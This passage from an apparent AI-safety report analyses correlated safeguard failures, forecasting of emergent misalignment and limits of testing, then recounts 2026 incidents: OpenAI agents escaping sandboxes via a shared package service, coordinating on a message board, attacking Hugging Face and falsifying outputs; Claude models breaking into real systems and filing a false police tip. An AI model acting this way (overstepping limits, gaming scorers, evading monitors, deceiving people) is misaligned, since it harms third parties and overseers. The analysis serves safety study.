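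Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain", and their text doesn't always match their table. In the text, they raise deception and collusion as possible problems for iterated amplification, but the table lists neither as a weakness. They also count extreme capability as a weakness of Scientist AI, but the table marks this as unclear.

A bigger limitation is that the table shows which weaknesses the techniques share, not how often they would fail together. Two techniques could both be vulnerable to deception but fail on different models, much as the programs with the cosine mistake rarely failed on the same case. Dung and Mai do cite some direct evidence of joint failure, an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which three common training methods together could not remove a bad behavior that appeared only after a certain trigger.

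The study also leaves out monitoring, safety testing and governance, which Dung and Mai consider promising additions because they differ so much from the techniques in the table. Their results therefore give good reason to doubt a stack made only of training methods, but provide little evidence about one that also has a network block, a monitor and a way to shut the model down.

### Language models make many of the same mistakes

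Writing several versions of a program used to multiply its cost. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that language models have made programs much cheaper to write and people have started experimenting with many versions again. Developers also ask several models the same question or have one model review another's work. All these methods work better if the models make different mistakes.

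*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Models that picked randomly among the three wrong answers would have agreed 33% of the time. In a larger comparison of 349 models on about 12,000 questions, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

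A cross-check can miss a mistake when the programs it compares agree on a wrong answer. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that used two programs to control signals and turned the lights red whenever their results differed. The trains therefore stopped even when both programs were wrong, unless they were wrong in the same way, in which case nothing alerted anyone.

How often both models are wrong also matters. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by measuring how often both models give the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases where at least one is wrong. A pair of models scores well if they rarely fail together or if they make different mistakes when they do.

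Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. In the larger comparison by Kim and colleagues, coming from the same company raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a basic architecture raised it by about 8. In the smaller comparison, coming from the same company added only about 2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often than an average pair.

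More accurate models are wrong less often, so they may still fail together less often overall. A developer shouldn't pick a poor reviewer just because its mistakes are unusual. But these results suggest that as models improve, a larger share of their remaining mistakes will be ones other models also make.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how much shared errors can weaken a vote. When models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

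At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, which is the more relevant figure for safeguards that can each block an action alone. Every model was wrong on the other 1.6%. If the errors were independent and each model got only half the questions right, all 15 would be wrong on about 0.003%. Some of the 1.6% may come from errors in the answer key, but some questions still seem to be hard for every model, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory would predict. Letting any one of 15 models block an action would also stop a lot of harmless work.

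Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If $n$ forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have correlation $\rho$, averaging their predictions reduces the error as much as averaging this many independent forecasters:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

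This is about 1.2 for the three models and about 2.1 for three people with a correlation of 0.2. The paper takes its typical range of correlations for people, 0.1 to 0.3, from earlier research, so the comparison is loose. Some correlation is also unavoidable, because when something unlikely happens, everyone who thought it unlikely is wrong in the same direction.

### When one model reviews another

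Suppose a coding agent installs an abandoned charting package, mistaking it for the official one, because much of its training text still recommends the old package. A reviewing model from the same family probably learned from much of the same text, so it may approve the installation for the same reason. The reviewer could miss this mistake far more often than it misses mistakes on average.

Kim and colleagues found a version of this problem when one model grades another. They chose the most accurate model from each company as a judge and used its answers as the answer key. The judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they had made the same mistake. The effect was often greater for models from the judge's own company.

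Shared errors can also distort how developers measure their safeguards. If a model decides which of an agent's actions were harmful, it may overlook the same harmful actions as a reviewer from its own family. The reviewer's measured miss rate would then be too low, and any calculation that used it would be too optimistic. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pair of models against answers known to be correct.

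These studies used quizzes, résumés and forecasts rather than an agent's actions, and a reviewer can do things that a model answering a quiz can't, such as looking up who maintains a package. So the studies don't show that review by a model from the same family is useless, and Anthropic's reviewer does catch most dangerous commands from its coding agent. The studies do suggest that developers shouldn't count such a reviewer as an independent safeguard until they have measured how often it misses the agent's mistakes.

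### Making safeguards more independent

Knight and Leveson advised engineers not to rely on chance to produce different programs. Hardware designers look for ways redundant parts could fail together, then change the design to prevent those failures. AI developers can do the same by varying the data used to develop their safeguards, the people who develop them, the information each safeguard receives and the point at which it acts.

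Training safeguards on different data helps if the datasets also omit different dangers. A danger missing from the list used to train Anthropic's original input and output classifiers would probably be missing from the training examples for both. A second team could write its own list without reading the first and use it to train one of the classifiers.

Hiring different developers is probably the weakest of these measures if they all work from the same specification. Students at two universities made the same mistakes, and models from different companies share many errors. Outside developers are more useful if they also question the specification.

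Giving safeguards different information can stop one misleading input from affecting all of them, which is a good reason to withhold the agent's explanations from Claude Code's reviewer. Anthropic's pairing of a probe with a text classifier is another example.

Having safeguards act at different points may help most to make their failures independent, because each safeguard then has a different task. A backup system, for example, doesn't have to judge the agent's behavior.

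These differences matter less if the safeguards depend on the same equipment. Separate lists on one server can fail together, and so can barriers that rely on shared services or credentials, as happened in OpenAI's July incident. Designers therefore have to check whether safeguards share administrators, passwords or computers, as well as methods.

Diverse safeguards also take more work, since each new kind needs its own maintenance and expertise. Suppose a developer has a reviewer that misses 10% of harmful actions and can add only one more safeguard. A second reviewer misses only 8% overall, but it misses half of the harmful actions that the first reviewer misses, so together they miss 5%. A cruder safeguard misses 20%, but its misses are independent of the first reviewer's, so that pair misses only 2%. The cruder safeguard is the better choice, even though it performs much worse when tested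 alone. Dung and Mai similarly argue that research should often favor techniques with unusual weaknesses over somewhat more reliable ones that fail in the same conditions as other techniques.

To make this choice, developers need to run the safeguards on the same harmful cases and record which ones each safeguard misses. Anthropic did something close to this when it added layers one at a time and measured how many harmful answers still got through. The cases that get past every safeguard deserve the most attention, because adding more of the same safeguards won't stop them and a capable system looking for a way through would search for them.

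## Can emergent failures be predicted?

To measure how often safeguards fail together, developers need harmful cases to test them on, and they have none for emergent failures, which nobody has seen before. If researchers could predict these failures, developers could test for them and prepare safeguards in time. So far, researchers are fairly good at predicting how often a known kind of failure will happen, but much worse at predicting new kinds.

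### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported that on some tasks, such as those requiring several steps of reasoning, language models did no better than chance until they passed a certain size, then suddenly did far better. If dangerous abilities appear this way, tests on smaller models give no warning of them.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps might come from how researchers scored the answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that all-or-nothing scores can jump while the underlying measurements change smoothly. Suppose a correct answer is 20 tokens long and the scorer accepts only a perfect one. A model that gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{20}$.

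| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% |
| 70% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A researcher who recorded individual tokens would see steady progress, but one who recorded only whole answers would see almost none until about 80%, then a steep rise.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) recounts a reply by Du and colleagues, who found that some abilities appear only once a model's loss (how badly it predicts text) falls to a certain level, and that this threshold remains even with smoother scoring. Lu and colleagues argued instead that the supposedly new abilities come from memory, knowledge of language and examples in the prompt. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness as contested.

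The argument about scoring is less reassuring for safety than it may sound, because harm is often all-or-nothing too. If a harmful task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it, steady improvement at each step could take a model from almost never completing the task to completing it often. Developers can track the individual steps and extrapolate, but only if they know which task to worry about. Tipping points in the loss have a similar limitation, since somebody has to see an ability appear in one model before they can use the loss to predict when other models will gain it.

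### Narrow training and broad misbehavior

Emergent failures can also come from the way a model generalizes from its training. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models (trained them further on a small set of examples) to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The models then gave harmful and deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code, including some that said AI should enslave humans. This effect is called emergent misalignment. A developer worried about that training data would probably have checked the model's code rather than its answers about people.

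Other researchers have since found the same effect in several families of models and with other training data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three versions of a model, one fine-tuned on medical data, one on financial data and one on sports data. On 168 questions outside those subjects, they gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively. All three also became more likely to give misaligned answers that the medical version had written, which suggests that training on different narrow subjects can change a model in similar ways.

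In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that emergent misalignment can arise without anybody writing harmful examples. They trained models with reinforcement learning on coding tasks whose flaws allowed reward hacking. Models that learned to exploit the flaws went on to pretend to be aligned, sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced this with Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. By the end of training, the runs that had learned to cheat were cheating nearly every time. Misalignment rose at about the same point in training as cheating did. One of the evaluations gave the model an opportunity to frame a human colleague to gain influence. As a control, Jose and Stastny trained other copies on a version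 of the tasks without the flaws, and runs that never learned to cheat showed no comparable rise in misalignment.

Both teams found that they could prevent most of the damage by adding a short instruction to the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still cheated but did not become broadly misaligned. Without the instruction, the model probably associates cheating with bad behavior in general, so learning to cheat strengthens other bad behavior too.

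Jose and Stastny then tried to achieve the same thing in advance by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. This seemed likely to work because the same message had worked as an instruction. The model also seemed to accept the message, since it approved of reward hacking when asked directly, defended that view in debates, and rated its own cheating more favorably. But after reinforcement learning, it became more misaligned than the model that had not seen the documents. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on their combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model.

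The prediction failed here, although the theory was plausible and the model passed the tests of it. Further training produced the opposite of what the researchers wanted. The effect also varies between models. Jose and Stastny cite an outside replication that found no measurable benefit from the instruction and in which open models became misaligned only inconsistently. A developer therefore can't assume that either the problem or the remedy will carry over to a new model.

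### Forecasts before training

Researchers have begun to look for causes they could detect before training. Wang and colleagues (2025) found patterns inside models that correspond to a misaligned persona and seem to control emergent misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded a model's internal activity on test questions before the narrow training. These recordings could help predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be after training. If this holds up, the original model already contains some of the information needed to predict failures that now seem surprising.

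In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested such predictions by fine-tuning 17 models on 32 datasets and measuring 16 kinds of misbehavior, including deception and flattery. For each combination of model, dataset and misbehavior, a forecaster had to estimate the chance that the training would make the misbehavior meaningfully more common.

Chen and colleagues' best forecaster uses a language model to rate how strongly and how broadly a dataset encourages misbehavior. A simple formula combines those ratings with how often that misbehavior emerged in earlier experiments and how prone the model was to it before training. They fitted the formula to weaker models, then tested it on five stronger ones with new datasets.

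When the forecaster compared a combination in which misbehavior had emerged with one in which it hadn't, it rated the first as riskier about 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Leading models that Chen and colleagues simply asked for a forecast scored between 48% and 65%, and models that tried to predict their own behavior scored slightly below chance.

This is progress, but the forecasts are not yet accurate enough to decide whether a dataset is safe. On a test set where misbehavior emerged in half the combinations, the forecaster was right 69.7% of the time. In the original test set, misbehavior emerged in only about 22% of combinations. At that rate, about 39% of the forecaster's warnings would be correct if it were equally accurate whether or not misbehavior emerged. That would still help a developer choose which datasets to inspect first.

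The experiments also covered only fine-tuning on 1,000 examples and measured the result only with multiple-choice questions. The forecaster had to know which misbehavior to look for. Chen and colleagues propose hiding some kinds of misbehavior while building the forecaster, then checking whether it still flags the datasets that cause them. That would be a much better test of whether anyone can forecast an unforeseen failure.

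*SimHack* (2026) applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning by predicting when reward hacking will become detectable. The predictions held up when the researchers changed the model's size, the learning rate or the order of the tasks. The paper recommends the method for comparing the risks of different training plans, not as an exact substitute for the full training run.

### What clean tests can show

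Developers still rely mostly on testing the trained model. The calculation that required 3 million sessions to support a claim about password leaks also works in reverse. After $n$ independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

After 100,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000. If people use the model 100 million times a day, that rate would mean 3,000 failures a day. The true number may be much lower, but the tests can't establish that.

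Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explained why testing can't confirm the very low failure rates that safety-critical software needs. Suppose a program has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, and nobody has any other evidence about its reliability. On their assumptions, the chance that it will run for another $t$ hours without failing is

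$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of running for 1,000 more without failing. Civil aviation requires that catastrophic failures happen less than once in a billion hours. To have a 50% chance of running that long without failure, a program would first have to run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

Fixing faults during testing helps, but less and less as testing goes on. In one military-style command and control system, the average time to the next failure was 289 units after the 40th failure and 1,054 after the 130th. Reliability rose less than fourfold, but this took nearly 12 times as much testing. The common faults tend to appear first, so engineers fix them early and the rare ones remain. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.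 Each fix may also introduce a new fault.

A good record with earlier products adds less confidence than people might expect. If a method has succeeded on all $n$ previous products and nobody has other evidence about it, the chance that it will succeed on the next one is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

Safeguards that had held for eight models in a row would have a 90% chance of holding for the ninth. Even that estimate is probably too optimistic, because it assumes the ninth model resembles the others. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that engineers had no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. They also noted a common belief that a more novel design is more likely to behave in ways its designers didn't foresee.

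One solution was to design the surrounding system so that no single piece of software has to be extremely reliable. Under British nuclear guidelines, for example, engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than 1 time in 10,000. This supports the case for separate barriers, though developers would still have to show that the barriers don't fail together.

### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

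Statisticians can estimate how much is missing from a list of failures without knowing what it is. Alan Turing devised one such method, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose the developers of a coding agent have logged 1,000 failures and sorted them into kinds, such as deleting the wrong file or installing an abandoned package. If 40 kinds appear exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is

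$$\frac{40}{1{,}000} = 4\%$$

If the developers removed one failure from the log at random, there would be a 4% chance that the remaining 999 included nothing like it. The next failure can be treated much like the removed one, so there is also about a 4% chance that it will be unlike any failure in the log.

An estimate of 4% would mean that about 1 in 25 of the next failures will probably be of a kind the developers have not seen. It does not measure how serious those failures will be, and the one unfamiliar failure could do more damage than the other 24 together. The estimate also depends on how finely the developers divide failures into kinds, and it leaves out any failure that nobody noticed.

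Researchers sometimes know what behavior they fear but never see it in testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from tests that a model passes. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that produces a safe answer once might produce a harmful one in 1 out of 10,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues measured this probability for each test query, either by repeating the query or by calculating how likely the model was to write a particular harmful answer.

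Most of the risk usually comes from a few queries. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability of harm that only 1 query in $n$ exceeds, which is a rough estimate for the worst of $n$ queries. Jones and colleagues found that it tends to follow

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest test queries. In the invented example below, each tenfold increase in queries cuts the exponent in the probability by a third. The first two rows come from tests, and the last two are forecasts.

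| Number of queries | Probability of harm from the worst query | As a fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10^{-6}$ | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | $10^{-4}$ | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | $10^{-2.67}$ | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | $10^{-1.78}$ | about 1 in 60 |

The forecast shows that somebody will probably find a much more dangerous query after release, even if the developer saw no harmful answers to 1,000 queries and might think the model is safe.

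Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against larger tests. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk from the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across a wider range of tests, their method underestimated the risk from the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they give developers false confidence. The method also worked reasonably well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power and avoiding shutdown.

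A tenfold error is tolerable for deciding whether a behavior needs attention before release. But because the forecast depends on only ten queries, an unlucky sample can distort it. Jones and colleagues also tested only people who don't adapt their queries to the model's answers, whereas a real attacker would.

### Simulating a release

OpenAI has tried to predict a wider range of misbehavior by simulating a model's deployment before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed the final answer from each, and had the new model write its own. Another model checked these answers for 20 kinds of misbehavior, and the researchers compared the results with what happened after release. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

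When a kind of misbehavior became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the kinds that OpenAI's older tests also covered, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older tests. But for GPT-5.4, its forecasts across all 20 kinds were no better overall than assuming that the rates would stay the same, partly because many of them barely changed.

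The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, and engineers may be able to reduce those differences.

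Calculator hacking is also the researchers' best evidence that a simulation can reveal a new kind of failure. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, before OpenAI was tracking it, and they found that an automated review of simulated conversations would have caught it before release. This is encouraging, but they found it in hindsight and for only one fairly common behavior.

Another advantage of simulation is that models have more trouble recognizing it as a test. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to judge which conversations were tests, it flagged at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests and 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

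Simulations will still usually miss very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has about a 10% chance of including it. Researchers could sample risky conversations more heavily and correct for this in their estimate, but only if they know which conversations are risky.

### When the model changes

The $3/n$ bound, the Good–Turing estimate and the forecasts by Jones and colleagues all assume that the system and its use stay the same, an assumption that fails when a new model is introduced.

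If an old model completes each step of the 20-step harmful task half the time, it completes the whole task about once in a million attempts, so 100,000 tests would probably not show it doing so even once. The developers would correctly conclude that the old model's completion rate was below 3 in 100,000. That limit doesn't apply to a new model that gets each step right 90% of the time, which would complete the task in 12% of attempts, about 4,000 times more often than the limit allows.

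The other two methods would not have helped. The old model's failure log would probably contain no example of this failure, and the 4% estimate covers only what the old model might do next. A forecast from the old model's riskiest queries would also apply only to that model. Developers can repeat all these measurements on the new model, but they would have to start with no record of its failures.

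People also use a better model differently. If a coding agent becomes reliable enough to manage a company's servers, the company may let it, and earlier conversations would not show how it behaves in that role. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the simulation would work after a sudden change in what a model can do or access.

Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecasts while people use the model, so that the data reflect the current system. Developers can also test early versions during training, when warning signs such as complex cheating may appear. Both approaches help developers discover changes sooner, but somebody still has to recognize what the new data mean.

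### The ceiling on measurement

To judge whether a new model has crossed a capability threshold, developers have to measure what it can do, and one of the best-known measures no longer works well for the strongest models. This measure, METR's time horizon, is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model can complete half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures, so it needs some tasks that the model can't do.

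METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its updated task collection had relatively few tasks that the latest models failed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. A developer who set a threshold at 24 hours could not tell from that interval whether the model had crossed it.

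Estimates for recent models also depend more on how researchers analyze the data than estimates for older models do. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake in its statistical model had lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones.

METR is working on harder tasks, but it has to keep adding them. Its January results showed time horizons doubling about every 131 days since 2023. If that pace continued, doubling the length of the longest tasks would keep the measure useful for only about four more months.

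A 50% success rate is often enough to make a dangerous ability worrying, but far too low to trust an agent with important work. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a model's 99% time horizon, the length of task it completes 99% of the time, would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. That agrees with the $3/n$ bound, since 300 tests without a failure would support a failure rate below 1%. The tasks would also need to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them were broken, a perfect model would score 98%, and METR would estimate its 99% time horizon as zero.

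Even with longer tasks, it would be unclear what a high score means. METR points out that the tasks in one of its main collections are self-contained, whereas most human work that takes months involves other people. A model could therefore have a time horizon of several months and still be unable to do many jobs that take that long.

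## How safeguards performed in the unforeseen failures of 2026

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic predicted the most serious incidents that its models caused in 2026, although both had warning signs they could have used. These incidents are the best test so far of the five views about unforeseen failure, because they show how real safeguards performed in events nobody had planned for. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, but outside investigators examined part of OpenAI's case.

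### Agents that left each other notes

On May 8, an OpenAI agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files from the internet, but its sandbox blocked access to them. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. According to OpenAI's incident report, the agent kept looking for a way to get the files and, in the process, saved a file of its own to Artifactory, a service that supplied many agents with software packages. Four days later, an agent that lacked a file for a similar task left a note on the service asking others to upload it. The next day, other agents found notes like this and began writing their own.

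OpenAI's designers had assumed that agents working on separate tasks would stay separate. Each agent had its own sandbox, with controls on its outside connections. The package service was partly a safeguard, since it let agents install packages without contacting public sites. But many agents shared a login for it, and they could leave notes there without exploiting any flaw.

By May 26, agents had also used the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed the notes and some of the forbidden internet use at about the same time. Yet in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board.

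### Three alerts

On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, gained administrator control of the package service. The next day, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual scanning of the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the test and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. The agents kept control of the service for another week, until their heavy use crashed it late on July 4.

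A second alert followed on July 5, and this time responders discovered the takeover. They took the service offline that day and canceled the agents' credentials. Over the next day they blocked the flaw they had found and removed the shared login from new jobs. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7.

The rebuilt service kept agents off the internet for about 47 hours. Early on July 8, agents got through it again using a previously unknown flaw, and later that day they started a new message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. Once the agents could run code on one of Hugging Face's machines, they gained administrator access to several groups of the company's machines in less than 13 hours.

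OpenAI reports no alert during the attack on Hugging Face. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. The third alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, while agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later, and on July 20 they found evidence linking OpenAI's agents to the Hugging Face attack.

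| Safeguard | Status in June and July | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Production classifiers, prompts and tool-call review | Off for these tests | No effect |
| Monitoring of the models' reasoning | Not running on these tests | No effect |
| Sandbox | On | Some agents got out |
| Network block | On | It refused direct connections, but agents got around it through the package service |
| Security monitoring | On | It raised alerts on June 27, July 5 and July 19 |
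| On-call staff | On duty | They let the run continue in June, repaired the service on July 5 and stopped the tests on July 19 |

The June alert came two weeks before the attack and gave OpenAI a good chance to prevent it. The people who investigated the alert identified the message board. They may have let the run continue because agents in a hacking test are supposed to do things that look like hacking, so a real intrusion is easy to mistake for part of the test. Under OpenAI's newer rule, responders pause an activity unless they can show that a serious alert is false. This rule might have stopped the run, but only if OpenAI's system had rated the scanning as serious.

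### One service behind several barriers

The sandboxes, the network block and the separation between agents were less independent than they looked, because all three made an exception for the package service. Agents that misused that service could communicate with each other, reach the internet and eventually attack the machines it ran on. Each safeguard still worked to some extent; on July 9, for example, the network block refused an agent's attempt to connect directly to the internet.

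This is a clear case of common-cause failure. More sandboxes or network rules of the same kind would have added little protection, because they would have needed the same exception.

The shared login explains only part of the problem. Responders removed it from new jobs after the July 5 alert, but agents had a working message board again within days. METR's investigators understood that the service does not keep its users' activity separate, so agents could leave messages with only the permission they needed to install packages. Separate logins might have made it easier to see which agent was doing what, but they wouldn't have closed the channel. After July 20, OpenAI removed the service from that research environment, which follows Leveson's advice to remove a hazard instead of guarding it.

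The monitoring was not fully independent of the barriers either. On July 19, agents obtained credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used these credentials, but a monitor is a poor backup if an agent that defeats the barriers can also tamper with the monitor.

The two reports also differ on whether agents altered the records that people relied on. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. METR found false command outputs in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI gave it. The changes METR saw were small tests, and the agents' preparation for them remained visible, but METR could not rule out having missed better-hidden changes.

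### Impossible tasks and a check that did not exist

The agents attacked Hugging Face to pass their test. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model despite many attempts, and the benchmark's creators say that some may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

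OpenAI concluded that the agents were trying to find the solutions online. METR thinks they were mostly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out the secret values they had to submit, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any value they had not obtained in the intended way.

Hundreds of agents attacked another company partly to get around a safeguard that OpenAI had not built. According to METR, the agents could have submitted the values and passed. An analyst who asked why an agent might attack an outside company would probably not have listed this as a cause.

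The agents' failures were also far from independent. Of the 533 agents METR looked at that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. Many recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they tended to help other agents. Knowing how often a single agent would attack an outside company would have been little help in estimating the chance that 700 would do so together.

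METR's account has limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI models, which they describe as often unreliable, to read the transcripts. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI could remove confidential information before publication. METR also acknowledges considering whether a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, though it stands by its conclusions.

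### Warning signs in training

OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that models had increasingly learned to probe systems outside their tasks. In one case, an agent had to publish a post with a specified time on a practice website that had no way to set one. The agent took control of the computer it was using, changed the time and received a reward. Such probing became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the main model behind the attack.

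The records also show that counting unauthorized messages between agents, without regard to their seriousness, could have hidden the danger. The overall rate stayed roughly constant during that run, but the rate of more serious messages, such as those sharing data the agents were not meant to share, rose sharply.

An experiment by Anthropic supports the idea that rewards for cheating contribute to this kind of behavior. Its researchers trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulated tests, the model then tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models.

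Flawed training tasks are also fairly common. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April, it flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that models could exploit. Developers therefore knew about this weakness before the summer, and OpenAI could have seen its effects in its own records. But few people seem to have expected the result. One of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

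### Anthropic's tests were not offline

OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21, and two days later Anthropic began reviewing its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company checked 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. It found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into outside organizations' real systems. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the first day of the review, found the incidents on the second, and sent notices to the three organizations on July 27. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

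The designers had assumed that these test environments were offline, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built them, left the internet connection open. Anthropic had deliberately switched off the production safeguards, so isolation from the internet was the only barrier, and no one knew it was missing. Anthropic had also told Claude that there was no internet access, which gave the model a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise.

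Nothing raised an alert in the three incidents, which involved six of the 141,006 runs. Anthropic monitored some risky tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random check of 5% of the runs would have had about a 26% chance of including at least one of the six.

The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it was attacking a real company and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 convinced itself that it was still in a simulation and published a harmful software package, which 15 real systems installed. A third model, which Anthropic had built for internal research, stopped when it realized that its target was real.

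In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, before the outside investigators began work, Anthropic discovered that its first search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This turned up the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

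In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it tried to abort its task and could not. The incident also suggests that developers should give a model a way to give up. This fallback would take little effort to build, and designers could add it without predicting why a model might need it.

### Anthropic changes its explanation

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It argued that the models had believed, perhaps reasonably, that everything they reached was simulated. It also noted with cautious optimism that its newest model had stopped on its own.

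By September, Anthropic had tested this explanation by rerunning parts of the transcripts with different evidence. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when given clearer evidence that its surroundings were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The internal research model that had stopped in the original incident continued its attack in most of the reruns, so its good behavior may have been luck. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The company regrets relying so heavily on what the models said they believed.

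Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions in a separate test where the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access, so closing the open connection would not have been a sufficient safeguard. In a simulation based on the original incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, but Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts behavior on the real internet.

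### A false tip to the police

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed another set of incidents. In the most widely reported one, the company had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model came to a page about an unsolved murder and filled in the police tip form. It wrote that it had seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description.

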